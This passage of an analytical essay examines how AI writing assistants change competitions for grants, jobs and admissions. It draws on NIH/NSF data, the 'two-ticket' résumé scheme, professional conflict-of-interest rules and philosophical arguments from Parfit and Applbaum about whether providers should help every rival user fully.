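Projects with more AI text were less distinctive. NSF awards at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 places out of 100 lower than those at the 25th percentile, and NIH awards ranked about 4 places lower. The shift is modest, and it is towards past winners rather than directly towards current rivals. But if many rivals move towards the same past winners, they will probably become more alike.

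The change seems to go beyond wording. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, the summaries' measured distinctiveness hardly changed. Either AI steers scientists towards familiar ideas, or scientists use it more for their safer projects, but the data don't show which.

At the NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher, but at the NSF there was no significant relationship. NIH grants with more AI text also produced about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but not a larger number of highly cited ones.

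If AI caused the 4-point advantage at the NIH, that advantage would shrink as other applicants caught up. The funded projects would still be closer to last year's, and that similarity matters more to the public than which scientists won.

### How selectors can respond

The employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work histories, which are harder for AI to improve than letters. In markets where applicants have little history, Galdin and Silbert suggest better screening tests or short trial hires that let employers judge people by their work. Both cost more than reading a letter, and a trial also takes up the applicant's time.

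Selectors can also try to spot AI writing and mark it down, as the admissions officers were doing informally. About a third of the essays the officers thought were more likely to be AI were written by people, according to GPTZero's classification. An applicant with a plain, polished style could therefore lose a place because of a suspicion they never hear about.

Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, propose that employers give everyone the help instead. Their concern is unequal access. They found that better and more expensive models raised résumés' scores in screening software more than cheap ones did, so an employer may end up selecting the people with the best AI. They also found that a second AI rewrite changes a résumé much less than the first. Their "two-ticket" scheme makes use of this:

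1. The employer chooses a scoring program and a pass mark, and doesn't reveal either.
2. Each applicant submits a résumé, with or without AI improvements.
3. The employer has its own AI model improve every submitted résumé.
4. The program scores both versions and keeps the higher score.
5. The applicant goes through if that score reaches the pass mark.

Consider a résumé that would fail without any help. Let p be the chance that the applicant's own AI would lift it over the pass mark, and q the chance that the employer's AI would. In the model, the two chances are independent, so the applicant goes through with probability

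1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose that under ordinary screening, the chance p is 60% for someone with an expensive model and 20% for someone with a cheap one, a gap of 40 points. If q is 50%, the second ticket raises their chances to 80% and 60%, which halves the gap. In general, the second ticket multiplies the gap by 1 − q. Repeated rewriting by a strong enough model would eventually remove the gap.

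Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, and counted an applicant as qualified if their occupation matched the job. The employer and a randomly chosen half of the applicants could use GPT-4o. When the other half had no AI, the scheme raised the share of qualified applicants who passed from 22% to 38% for the design job, and cut the gap between applicants with and without GPT-4o from 27 points to 1. For the project management job, the share rose only from 11% to 14% and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the other half had GPT-4o-mini, a free model, there was little or no gap to close.

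The scheme relies on the AI improving the style of a résumé without changing the facts. Cohen and colleagues told the models not to add facts, but checked only a sample of the results. An employer that scores an invented qualification makes its selection worse. The employer also has to choose a suitable model, which is difficult because employers seldom know which models their applicants use. A model that is too weak does little for applicants without AI, but one that is stronger than anything the applicants have may let unqualified people reach a pass mark that used to keep them out.

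The second ticket also doesn't restore the information that letters carried when they took effort to write. It makes polish count for less, which is fair to people who can't afford a good model, but it doesn't help employers tell which applicants understood the job or wanted it most.

The scheme also has no fixed number of places, since everyone who reaches the pass mark goes through. An employer that can interview only ten people would have to raise the mark as scores went up. The second ticket could still change which ten people it interviewed, perhaps for the better.

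## Rules for human advisers whose clients compete

Lawyers, estate agents and investment advisers have long worked for clients who compete with each other, and their rules set out what they owe each client. An adviser is in a harder position than an employer that runs every résumé through its own AI, because the employer can treat all the applicants alike, while each client expects the adviser to take their side.

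### Lawyers and the two eyeglass inventors

US states adapt their binding rules on lawyers' conflicts of interest from a model, the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*. Under the model rule, a lawyer has a conflict if the work for one client is "directly adverse" to another, as when the lawyer sues one client on behalf of another, or if there is a significant risk that duties to somebody else will materially limit what the lawyer can do for a client.

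According to a comment in Kansas Courts' version of *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer may have a conflict merely from having to cross-examine a client who is a witness in another client's case. But acting for two business competitors, such as rival bakeries, in unrelated lawsuits ordinarily isn't a conflict and may not need their consent, because they are "only economically adverse". A law firm that is helping one client buy a company, though, can't help another client bid for the same company unless both agree.

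Chris Maling hired the law firm Finnegan in 2003 to patent his design for eyeglasses without screws. Lawyers in its Boston office worked for him until 2009 and obtained four patents. During that time, lawyers in its Washington office were seeking patents for Masunaga, a Japanese company with its own screwless glasses. Maling sued the firm when he found out. He said he had paid it more than $100,000 and spent millions developing his product, and would not have made the investment if he had known the firm was also working for Masunaga.

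The highest court in Massachusetts dismissed Maling's claim. Cordy (2015) explained for the court in *Chris E. Maling vs. Finnegan, Henderson, Farabow, Garrett & Dunner, LLP* that a firm does not automatically break the rule by seeking patents for two competitors with similar inventions. Maling and his competitor Masunaga wanted different patents for similar devices, and both succeeded. Cordy compared them to two companies that had used one law firm to apply for radio licenses. Those companies would have been in conflict if one station's signal interfered with the other's, but nobody had shown that it would.

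The court ruled on Maling's complaint before hearing any evidence. It held only that he had not alleged enough to show a conflict, not that the firm had behaved well. Cordy also described what would have made the case different.

| What the firm does | Is it a conflict? |
|---|---|
| Seeks separate patents for two similar devices | Not in itself |
| Acts for both when the patent office will probably have to decide which of them invented the same thing | Yes, because only one can win |
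| Narrows one client's application because of what is in the other's | Probably |
| Advises one client on whether the other could sue | Probably |
| Uses one client's secrets to help the other | Yes |

If the patent office had been likely to hold a contest between the two inventors, the firm would have had to tell both and get their consent, or withdraw. In an earlier case, a firm applied for patents for a company and, two weeks later, for one of its former employees. The patent office granted the employee's patent first and rejected the company's application. The firm then narrowed the company's claims to avoid the employee's, a practice patent lawyers call "claim shaving". Cordy thought this at least raised the question of whether the firm had closed off options the company should have had.

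In 2008 Maling asked the law firm he shared with Masunaga for an opinion on whether Masunaga might sue him for infringement. The firm declined, and he said that he lost financing as a result. Cordy thought declining was proper because giving the opinion would probably have set the two clients directly against each other. But the firm perhaps should not have taken Maling on if it had agreed at the outset to provide such opinions, or if it should have foreseen that he would need one.

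Using different offices made little difference, because one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for the whole firm. Cordy said firms need a robust system for detecting conflicts but did not specify a minimum check.

### Estate agents with two buyers for one house

Two buyers can't both get the same house, so an estate agent who acts for both has a more obvious problem. In 2001 Mounir Abdel-Hak, a jeweler, wanted to buy a former convent across the street from his shop in Dearborn, Michigan. His agent, Ally Saad, prepared an offer of $499,900 that depended on a mortgage. The seller instead accepted $501,000 in cash from Jason Saad, who worked in the same office as the agent. Both offers let the nuns stay rent free until the following January.

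The dispute reached a bankruptcy court, which had to decide whether bankruptcy could cancel any debt that the agent, Ally Saad, owed Abdel-Hak. In *Abdel-Hak v. Saad (In Re Saad)*, Shefferly (2004) found that Saad had acted for both buyers at once and had intended to deceive Abdel-Hak by not telling him, and that this silence was a material misrepresentation. Abdel-Hak said he would have offered cash and at least $10,000 more if he had known of the rival offer.

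Abdel-Hak still lost. The judge did not find that the agent had passed on the terms of his offer, despite the matching clause about the nuns. Several people had bid, and nothing showed that Abdel-Hak would have won with a loyal agent. He had also testified that he thought the agent was a crook, so he could hardly claim to have relied on him. The case shows how hard it can be for a client to prove harm, even when a court accepts that the adviser hid a conflict.

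Michigan Realtors' *Divided Loyalties* (2020), guidance from the state's association of estate agents, concludes from the case that once two clients want the same house, their agent should tell both, so that they know they can't rely on the agent for advice about the terms of their offers. Many contracts in Michigan already warn buyers that their agent may act for someone else who wants the same property, but according to the guidance that warning isn't enough.

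Regulators elsewhere disagree about whether the agent may continue at all.

| Place | May one agent act for two buyers of one house? | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | No, even with their consent, outside a narrow exemption | Drop both, or keep one if both agree |
| Ontario | Yes, if both consent in writing | Treat them impartially and give neither an advantage |
| South Carolina | Yes | Tell both in writing that neither will get the other's confidential information |

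The exemption in British Columbia is for remote areas with few agents. Elsewhere, an agent who finds that two clients want the same home can keep one of them only if both sign an approved form, according to the *FAQ* from BCFSA, the province's financial services regulator. BCFSA's *Conflicts of Interest (With Multiple Clients)* adds that the agent should help a client find another agent before dropping them, and must keep that client's secrets afterwards. It also tells agents to consider whether what they know about the dropped client could influence them, even unconsciously.

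Ontario lets one agent represent two buyers who want the same house, but each buyer gets less help. RECO's *Multiple representation*, a bulletin from the province's regulator, warns that neither client is fully represented. The agent can't suggest what price to offer, which is probably the advice a buyer most wants. The agent must tell each client about the other as soon as the conflict is known, and waiting until someone makes an offer is almost always too late. If a third client wants the same house, the agent needs new consent from all three.

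South Carolina's law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires much less and mainly protects secrets. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 18.86.050* allows two brokers from the same larger firm to each represent a buyer of the same property, and this alone does not count as disloyalty. The Massachusetts court took the opposite view of lawyers in separate offices.

### Admissions consultants

An admissions consultant may have several clients applying to the same university. The United States does not license these consultants, so the codes of their professional associations bind only members. The rules for lawyers and estate agents suggest different ways to handle competing applicants, depending on whether the applicants are more like two inventors or two buyers of a house.

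A calculation helps to decide. Suppose n equally good applicants compete for a fixed number of places, k, and two of them, Ana and Ben, share a consultant. If Ana gets a place, k − 1 places remain for the other n − 1 applicants. If she doesn't, k places remain for them. Ana's success therefore lowers Ben's chance by

k/(n − 1) − (k − 1)/(n − 1) = 1/(n − 1).

However many places there are, Ana's success lowers Ben's chance of getting one by 0.005 percentage points if there are 20,000 applicants, and by about one point if there are 100. If they are the only two candidates for a scholarship and she wins it, he has no chance. At a large university, a consultant can reasonably treat the two as economic competitors and help both fully. For the scholarship, the consultant should tell them about each other at once, and probably refer one of them elsewhere.

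A consultant should keep each client's secrets, however many places there are. If Ana plans to write about repairing her grandfather's fishing boat, the consultant shouldn't suggest boats to Ben. If Ben writes about one too, a selector who reads both essays may distrust them both.

### Investment advisers and limited trades

Investment advisers often can't get enough of an investment for every client who wants it. Suppose one client wants 1,500 of a company's new bonds and another wants 500, but the adviser can get only 1,000. Splitting them in proportion to what each client wanted would give the clients 750 and 250. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), doesn't require this or any other method. An adviser may take account of each client's goals, and can agree with a client never to offer them certain kinds of investment.

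An adviser whose clients compete must explain how it will handle conflicts between them, in enough detail for clients to accept or refuse the method. Saying only that the firm has "other clients" isn't enough. The adviser also can't say that a conflict "may" exist when it already does. If a conflict is too complicated for clients to understand, the adviser must remove it or reduce it until they can.

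The SEC's draft said that advisers must treat all clients fairly when dividing investments among them. The SEC removed that sentence after some firms objected that it might stop them from giving an investment to one client rather than another, even when both had agreed to this. An adviser must still act in each client's best interest, but clients can agree to unequal shares.

An adviser can secretly favor a client by waiting to see how trades turn out before deciding who owns them. Suppose an adviser spends £100,000 on each of two bonds in the morning, and by evening one is worth £101,000 and the other £99,000. If the adviser assigns the bonds only then, he or she can give one client the £1,000 gain and the other the £1,000 loss without having predicted either. After 200 such days, the favored client is £200,000 ahead and the other is £200,000 behind. An adviser who records the owners before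 buying can't do this.

Prosecutors accused Kenneth Leech, a former bond manager at Western Asset Management, of cherry-picking trades in this way on a scale of more than $600 million. Stempel (2026), in *Former star US bond manager Kenneth Leech pleads guilty to obstructing ‘cherry-picking’ probe*, reports that he admitted obstructing the SEC's investigation and that prosecutors would drop the fraud charges. The cherry-picking therefore remains an allegation. Leech later agreed to pay $3 million to settle the SEC's civil case, according to Kelly (2026), in *Former Western Asset Management star bond manager fined $3 million*.

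His former employer, Western Asset, agreed to pay far more. Its penalty was $100 million, for failing to take reasonable steps to detect and prevent the alleged scheme, according to NYU SEED, a database of securities enforcement cases. The SEC based its case on a comparison of clients' portfolios, some of which received trades with large first-day gains while others received trades with large first-day losses. Someone looking at a single client's account might have attributed the results to luck.

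### Duties the professions share

Six duties recur in the professions' rules, though not every profession applies all of them to every conflict. Most of these duties have a fairly natural equivalent for an AI assistant.

| Duty | For a human adviser | For an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Work properly for every client you keep | Don't weaken one user's application to help another |
| Confidentiality | Keep clients' secrets, even after the work ends | Don't carry one user's plans into another's conversation |
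| No secret favoritism | Don't quietly give a preferred client the better deal | Don't quietly give some users better help |
| Disclosure | Tell clients about a real conflict in specific terms | Say when many rivals are getting the same recommendation |
| Consent | Let clients accept or refuse the arrangement | Let users decide what to do once they know |
| Withdrawal | Stop if you can't serve them all properly | Say what help you won't give, so users can look elsewhere |

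The professions disagree most about consent. Business competitors may not need to consent to sharing a lawyer. House buyers in Ontario who are competing through the same agent must consent, while in British Columbia the arrangement is usually unacceptable even if both buyers agree to it. A likely reason is that an agent's advice on price is of little use to a buyer if the agent is also advising the other bidder. An AI assistant that recommends a sum to two people bidding for the same house has the same problem, but one that only corrects their spelling doesn't.

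The rules also differ on what a client still gets after consenting. In Ontario, both buyers lose the agent's advice on price, but a client who lets an investment adviser divide up scarce bonds is still entitled to advice in their best interest.

The duty of loyalty matters for any plan to give varied advice. In the two-school example, sending Ben to the lesser school was good advice for him if a seat there was worth more to him than competing for the better one. If it was worth less, sending him there would resemble claim shaving, because the adviser would be reducing one client's prospects to make room for another. A provider that intends to do this should at least tell Ben, so he can decide for himself.

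### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

A law firm can ask each new client for the names of everyone involved and check them against a list. An assistant's users rarely give such details. One may paste in a job advertisement, while another who is applying for the same job asks only for help with "a letter for a lab job".

Even a perfect check would find too many conflicts for the usual remedies. In the example of the five apprenticeships, the assistant recommended A to 186 people. Under British Columbia's rule for house buyers, it could help none of them with A, or only one if everyone agreed. In Ontario, one person's refusal could prevent it from helping the rest. Sending people to another assistant would help little, because that assistant also advises many rivals and may well recommend A too.

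The rules for lawyers and estate agents also cover conflicts between particular clients. That works when a lawyer represents two inventors or an agent represents two buyers. But as with the hundred applicants, an assistant's effect on any one rival can be too small for a lawyer to call it a conflict, even though the total effect across all rivals is large. The investment rules fit this problem better because they cover how an adviser divides opportunities among all its clients.

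Confidentiality may be easier for an assistant than for a person. An estate agent remembers what one buyer was willing to pay when advising the next, but an assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no such memory. This protection weakens if the provider trains future models on users' conversations, or lets colleagues share an assistant with a common memory. Counting how many people asked about A also uses their conversations. A total of 186 doesn't reveal anyone's plans, but a total of two might reveal one person's plans to the other.

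Even if an assistant keeps each user's secrets, two users can still get the same idea. Cordy mentions a case in which a law firm used nearly identical language in patent applications for two competitors. The court let the claim proceed because the wording could mean that the firm had misused one client's information. Similar wording from an assistant would be weak evidence of misuse, since copies of one model often give the same answer without sharing any memory. An assistant could suggest the same story about repairing a boat to a thousand applicants without having taken it from any of them.

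None of the professional rules directly addresses giving many competing clients the same advice. A human consultant who gave a thousand clients the same essay idea would be doing poor work but would notice the repetition. An assistant doesn't notice it across separate conversations, so the provider should have a duty to check for it. The SEC applied a similar principle when it penalized Western Asset, holding the firm responsible for patterns that its clients couldn't see.

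Disclosure also needs some adjustment. Users already know that other people use the assistant, so stating this in the terms of service wouldn't help them, and it would be far too vague to meet the SEC's standard for investment advisers. A more useful warning would be "I recommend A to about six in ten people with records like yours, and it has 60 places." The user could then add B or C to their list. For a cover letter, the assistant might warn that other applicants are probably getting similar drafts and suggest adding details that only the user could know.

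Giving paying users better help is harder to classify. On Freelancer.com, only workers on the more expensive plans could use the letter-writing tool. The price list was public, so this wasn't secret favoritism, and investment clients can agree to unequal treatment. But the losing rival may be on the free plan or not be a user at all, and hasn't agreed to it. Professional rules protect clients but few other people. Whether that is good enough for an AI assistant is partly a moral question about competition.

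### What to look for in AI companies' rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave. Broad instructions to help the user and avoid harming others can't settle how a model should treat rival users, because a better cover letter does both: it helps one applicant and slightly harms the rest. Someone judging whether a company's rules cover the problem needs more specific answers:

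- May the assistant give a user a less promising recommendation to make room for other users, and must it tell them?
- May the company use the number of people who received a recommendation when it advises the next one?
- Does the assistant warn users when it knows that many rivals are getting the same advice?
- Which kinds of help, if any, does it refuse when two users want the same single prize?
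- Who at the company checks whether some groups of users are getting better advice than others?

A company can answer the first four questions in its instructions to the model. Answering the last requires people who can check records from many conversations, so an auditor should ask the company for the results of those checks as well as its written rules.

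## Choosing between full help for everyone and holding back

Before a company can write rules that settle how its assistant treats rival users, it has to decide whether the assistant should help all of them as well as it can.

### Fifty applicants for one grant

Suppose 50 equally good researchers have each written a proposal for the same grant, and each would give up 1,000 hours of other work to win it. A 1-in-50 chance is then worth 20 hours. An assistant can polish a proposal so that it is twice as likely to win as an unpolished one, but the researcher has to spend 6 hours answering its questions and checking its drafts. The table shows each researcher's expected gain in hours, after subtracting any time spent working with the assistant.

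| Proposals polished | Chance of each polished proposal | Value to its author | Value to each other applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 20.0 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 2.7% | 20.7 | 13.3 |
| 49 | 2.0% | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 14.0 | – |

Like the hundred applicants with their cover letters, each researcher is better off polishing, whatever the others do. All 50 therefore polish, and each ends up with 14 hours instead of 20.

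Whether the assistant is to blame for wasted effort depends on what the researchers would have done without it. If polishing by hand takes 40 hours, nobody would do it, because even the first to do it would gain only 19, so the assistant started the competition to polish. But if polishing by hand takes 9 hours, all 50 were already doing it and each was left with 11, so the assistant saves each of them 3 hours. The complaint about wasted effort is therefore strongest when an assistant makes a new kind of preparation worthwhile, and it can be wrong when the assistant only speeds up an old one.

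### The case for full help

Giving everyone the best available help treats users equally and doesn't require the provider to judge who deserves to win. It also respects users' aims. A researcher who asks for help with a grant application has already decided that the grant is worth applying for, and she knows better than the provider what it would mean for her work.

Full help also reaches people who can't pay a consultant. Suppose 10 of the 50 researchers have consultants who polish their proposals. Without the assistant, those 10 have a 3.3% chance each and the other 40 have 1.7%. If the assistant helps the 40, everyone has a 2% chance. But each of the 40 now spends 6 hours on the help, so their expected gain falls from 16.7 hours each to 14. They benefit only if the help takes them less than 3 hours and 20 minutes.

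Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools let researchers in theoretical computer science work faster and get better results. An assistant that held back help from everyone in a contest would eliminate those gains as well as the waste.

A user refused by one assistant can turn to another, so many refusals are pointless: they waste the user's time and leave rivals no better off. But that doesn't make every kind of help acceptable. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) considers a campaign strategist who smears an opponent and says that somebody else would have done it anyway. Applbaum accepts that this may be true but thinks it justifies little. Likewise, the fact that another assistant would invent a reference for an applicant does little to justify inventing one.

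### The case against full help

Much of the burden of full help falls on people who are not using the assistant. Suppose the assistant makes writing proposals so easy that each of the 50 researchers sends four instead of one. Each researcher still has a 2% chance, but the funder now has 200 proposals to read. If each proposal takes 12 hours of experts' time to review, the total review time rises from 600 hours to 2,400.

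Selectors may also learn less from applications, as employers on Freelancer.com did when cover letters stopped predicting good work. Proposals may become more alike, too. The American grants with more AI text were more similar to projects that the same agencies had funded the year before, and this could leave panels with fewer unusual ideas to choose from.

Selectors can defend themselves by asking for different evidence, and Feige expects AI to make reviewing faster and better too. If each of the 200 proposals takes 3 hours to review with an assistant's help, the funder again spends 600 hours reviewing. Lost variety is harder to make up for, because no single applicant has much reason to protect it.

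In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how a person stands relative to others. He compared the pursuit of them to a crowd standing on tiptoe, where everyone strains and nobody sees better. Polish on a grant proposal is largely positional, unlike the grant itself, which pays for research whoever wins.

Hirsch's comparison also suggests a reply, because people in a crowd differ in height and a box to stand on helps a short person much more than a tall one. Help that mostly lifts those who were behind changes who gets a view, even if the average view stays the same. On Freelancer.com, the tool did most for workers who had been writing generic letters, so its effect in that market was partly to help those who were behind catch up.

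### Parfit's two prisoners and their lawyers

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) studied cases in which everyone's clients are worse off because everyone does their duty. He starts from two prisoners who must each decide, without communicating, whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years. If both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 12. Confessing saves a prisoner 2 years whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners both confess and serve 10 years instead of 2.

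Parfit then supposes that the prisoners' lawyers make the decision. Each lawyer believes in putting the client first, and so has the client confess. Both lawyers do their duty, but their clients each serve eight extra years. Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. He thinks this often happens with duties to particular people, such as one's own children, pupils, patients and clients.

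This would happen to the 50 researchers if each had a separate adviser. Each adviser would serve their client best by polishing the proposal, but the researchers would all end up with 14 hours instead of 20.

One adviser serving all 50 researchers is in a better position than 50 separate advisers. Parfit's simplest cases require people with different aims whose choices don't influence each other. Two lawyers with one prisoner each fit that description, but a single lawyer acting for both prisoners could keep them both silent. Similarly, a provider serving all 50 can compare policies and see that the researchers are all better off if it polishes nobody's proposal than if it polishes everyone's. If it polishes all 50 anyway, it makes what Parfit counts as a mistake in moral arithmetic, because it judges each act only by its own effects even though the acts together do harm.

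A researcher might object that she asked for help, and that polish would improve her chances whatever the others did. The provider can reply that she does better if it refuses everyone than if it refuses no one. It is then appealing to her own interests, not asking her to sacrifice anything for her rivals or the funder.

When the rivals use several assistants, the dilemma returns, this time between providers. Parfit's answer is a threshold. Each adviser should stop putting their own clients first if they believe that at least k others will do the same, where k is the smallest number whose restraint leaves even their own clients better off than if everyone had put clients first. In the grant example, suppose h researchers go without polish while the other 50 − h have it. Each of the h researchers expects

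1,000/(100 − h) hours.

This exceeds the 14 hours each researcher would expect if everyone had full help once h reaches 29. If a provider with 20 of the 50 researchers stopped polishing, its users would expect only 12.5 hours each. With 30 researchers, they would expect 14.3, so by Parfit's rule the provider should hold back. But the 20 researchers using other assistants would then expect 22.6 hours each, and users who found this out would have a strong reason to leave.

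Philosophers disagree about what it proves when a moral theory is collectively self-defeating. Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, thinks it counts seriously against the theory, because morality is largely about how people act together and because Parfit's revision would remove the problem. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects Parfit's claim that a plausible morality can never be self-defeating in this way. A provider can leave the dispute open, because its users lose the hours either way.

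However, a provider can apply Parfit's argument only if it knows roughly how long the help takes, how much it improves a person's chances, what people would have done by hand and how many rivals are using something else. If polishing took no time, each researcher would keep the full 20 hours and the policy wouldn't defeat itself, although the funder might still learn less. For most contests, nobody has these figures. The argument therefore gives a provider good reason to study the most popular contests but little reason to turn away the next user.

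### What an adviser's role can excuse

A provider might answer that its job is to help its users and that protecting the funder is someone else's. Lawyers, lobbyists and campaign strategists defend themselves similarly, but Applbaum finds their arguments weaker than these professionals think.

Applbaum imagines two neighboring countries. In Badland, people cheat and poison one another for their own benefit. In Roland, everyone hands their affairs to a trustee, who does the same things out of duty to a client. One trustee sells a worthless painting for the best price she can get, and another lobbies for a law that lets his client dump toxic waste. The people of Roland are proud of their loyalty, but the harm is the same as in Badland. Applbaum concludes that a professional role can't ordinarily justify doing what would be wrong without it.

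An applicant who invents a publication wrongs the other applicants, even if an assistant does the inventing. But a researcher does nothing wrong by rewriting her own proposal until it is clear, even though this slightly reduces her rivals' chances, so an assistant needs no special permission to help her rewrite it.

Applbaum also distinguishes three defenses of institutions in which everyone takes a side. The boldest is that the result is best when everyone takes a side. The second is that if some people have someone on their side, everyone should, though it might be better if nobody did. The most modest is that the institution limits the damage from one-sidedness.

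The boldest claim fits a grant competition badly because applicants, unlike opposing sides in court, don't get to point out the flaws in each other's proposals. If they all use the same assistant, the panel may read similar arguments 50 times. The conditional claim fits much better. When 10 researchers already have consultants, helping the other 40 removes an advantage that had nothing to do with their research. So a provider can best defend helping everyone when only some rivals would otherwise get help, subject to the reservation about the 6 hours.

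Legal scholars have long argued over such defenses. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a first generation of legal ethicists tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers must justify their conduct in ordinary moral terms, while a second generation took a different approach. Perhaps the best reply to Applbaum is that fair contests change what people may do to each other. A boxer may hit an opponent in the ring but not in the street. Researchers who enter the same competition under published rules have accepted that they may lose to a better-written proposal, but not to someone who broke those rules.

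### When the contest itself is the problem

A different objection concerns how society allocates the jobs and places people compete for. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, argues that institutions can mistreat people by leaving them no way to secure an important good except by interfering with someone else's plan to secure one. Young (2022), in *Does Our Academic System Unnecessarily Pit People Against Each Other?*, gives the example of two undergraduates in the same class who both hope for a place on the same graduate program. Each may be better off if the other gets a lower grade, which makes it hard for them to cheer each other on.

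Hussain separates this complaint from the complaint that an institution gives some people an unfair advantage. Giving both students equally good assistants therefore doesn't resolve the first complaint, because they are still rivals and each now also has to keep up with the other's assistant.

But refusing to help them doesn't meet it either. The university decides how many places there are, and a student an assistant turns away still has to beat her classmate. Hussain's argument is mainly a reason for universities, employers and funders to change their contests.

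The provider takes on some responsibility as its assistant spreads. If nearly every applicant uses it and selectors come to expect essays of that standard, the provider has helped determine what applicants must do to compete. It can respond without refusing anyone help, for instance by having the assistant mention other good programs before starting the essay. Hussain's complaint applies only to important goods that people can't get in another way, so it is stronger for a scarce medical training place than for a logo competition.

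### Four ways of holding back

Refusing to help is easiest to defend when the contest forbids the help. Applicants to the American master's program in public policy had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. An assistant that knowingly writes an essay for one of them is helping to break a promise, which puts applicants who keep theirs at a disadvantage. If the assistant refuses, its provider is following a rule that the selector chose and that covers every rival, rather than imposing its own opinion. It can be harder to find out what the rule is, because some selectors forbid what others allow, and a user who asks for "a stronger introduction" may not mention where the text is going. The assistant can ask, but it can't do much if the user lies.

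A provider can also limit help equally for all users, for example by having the assistant comment on drafts but never write them. No user then loses ground to another, but all of them may lose ground to people who have consultants or use a different assistant. In the grant example, the limit benefits the researchers it covers only if it covers at least 29 of the 50. The limit also matters most to users who have nobody else to ask.

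Helping with substance but not polish keeps more of the benefit. Suppose 10 of the 50 proposals contain a design flaw that the panel would miss. A sound experiment is worth 5,000 hours of work to other scientists, and a flawed one is worth nothing. An assistant that finds all 10 flaws removes a 20% chance of wasting the grant, a gain of 1,000 hours on average. Polishing all 50 proposals takes 300 hours and adds nothing. Doing both is better than doing neither, but checking only the designs is better still, provided the checks take the researchers little time.

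Helping with the ideas but not the language works for grants because the funder is paying for the research. Cover letters and admission essays are meant to reveal something about the applicant, so for them the provider may do better to help with the language and leave the thinking to the applicant. Even for grants, refusing to polish the writing disadvantages people who write in a second language, since reviewers may undervalue a good idea in awkward English.

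Giving some users less help than others raises a different problem. If the provider polishes 25 of the 50 proposals, their authors expect 20.7 hours each and the other 25 researchers expect 13.3. The total is 850 hours, compared with 700 if all 50 are polished. A provider that cared only about the total would have a reason to turn half its users away or, worse, to deliberately give them weak drafts. Those 25 people would be worse off than under full help so that others could gain.

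A provider that follows a contest's rules, limits everyone equally or offers only certain kinds of help can give every user the same explanation of its policy. If it instead gives one user less help than her rival, a greater total benefit across users doesn't explain why she should be the one to get less. She trusted the assistant to do its best for her, and she can't see what her rival received, so unless someone tells her, she won't know to look for help elsewhere.

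The provider needs either a reason specific to her or a procedure she could have accepted in advance. It might openly give more help to people who have no consultant, or it might hold a public lottery. Before the draw, each of the 50 researchers would expect 17 hours, more than the 14 they would get if everyone's proposal were polished. The lottery is still a poor choice in this contest, because each would get 20 if nobody's proposal were polished. A lottery would make more sense for the Danish job advice, which seemed to do the most good when about half of the job seekers received it.

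### Limits set by selectors

Unlike a provider, which can restrain only its own users, a selector can restrain every rival. Parfit lists several ways out of his dilemmas, including rewards, penalties and changes in people's motives. One of the most direct is to make the self-serving choice impossible. For example, if the 50 researchers each sent four proposals, a limit of one each would cut the total from 200 to 50 without changing anyone's chance of success.

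Starting with the deadline of 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. It did so after some investigators submitted large numbers of applications. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled submissions of more than 40 different applications in a single round. The limit covers new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions, but not training grants or conference grants.

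NIH also said it would not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI had substantially developed the whole application or any section of it. If NIH detects this after making an award, it can withhold money, end the grant or refer the case for investigation as possible misconduct. AI may still help with "limited aspects" of an application, but NIH didn't say exactly what that covers, so an assistant can't be sure whether redrafting a page of someone's research plan is acceptable.

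The number of applications to NIH has kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended with the May 2026 advisory councils. For the January 2027 round, NIH already had more than 35,000 before the small-business deadlines. Its review panels now discuss 30% to 35% of applications in most meetings, instead of about half, so many more scientists get no discussion of their work. Applications in the middle third can still be funded, and every application gets written comments from three reviewers.

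These figures don't show that the limit failed, because there might have been even more applications without it. Other things also changed. A government shutdown in late 2025 delayed many review meetings. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that NIH made significantly fewer awards in each of the last two financial years, which may have led unsuccessful scientists to apply again.

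The limit was unlikely to reduce the total by much, because NIH expected it to affect relatively few investigators. If 20 of them had each planned to send 40 applications in a round, a limit of six would remove 680, or about 2% of 33,640. The limit can stop a few people from taking up a great deal of reviewers' time, but it doesn't stop thousands of scientists from each sending one or two more applications than they used to.

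STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for 2027 to keep the number of submissions low enough for proper discussion. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organizers wrote that the 2025 and 2026 conferences had each received about 800 papers and that it was reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list shows 1,665, more than twice the earlier number and slightly above the expected range.

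Unlike NIH, STOC lets authors use AI to write their papers, provided they disclose anything beyond light editing. But an author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set a deadline of 16 November 2026 and treated any paper without a video as withdrawn, so the number under review may be below 1,665.

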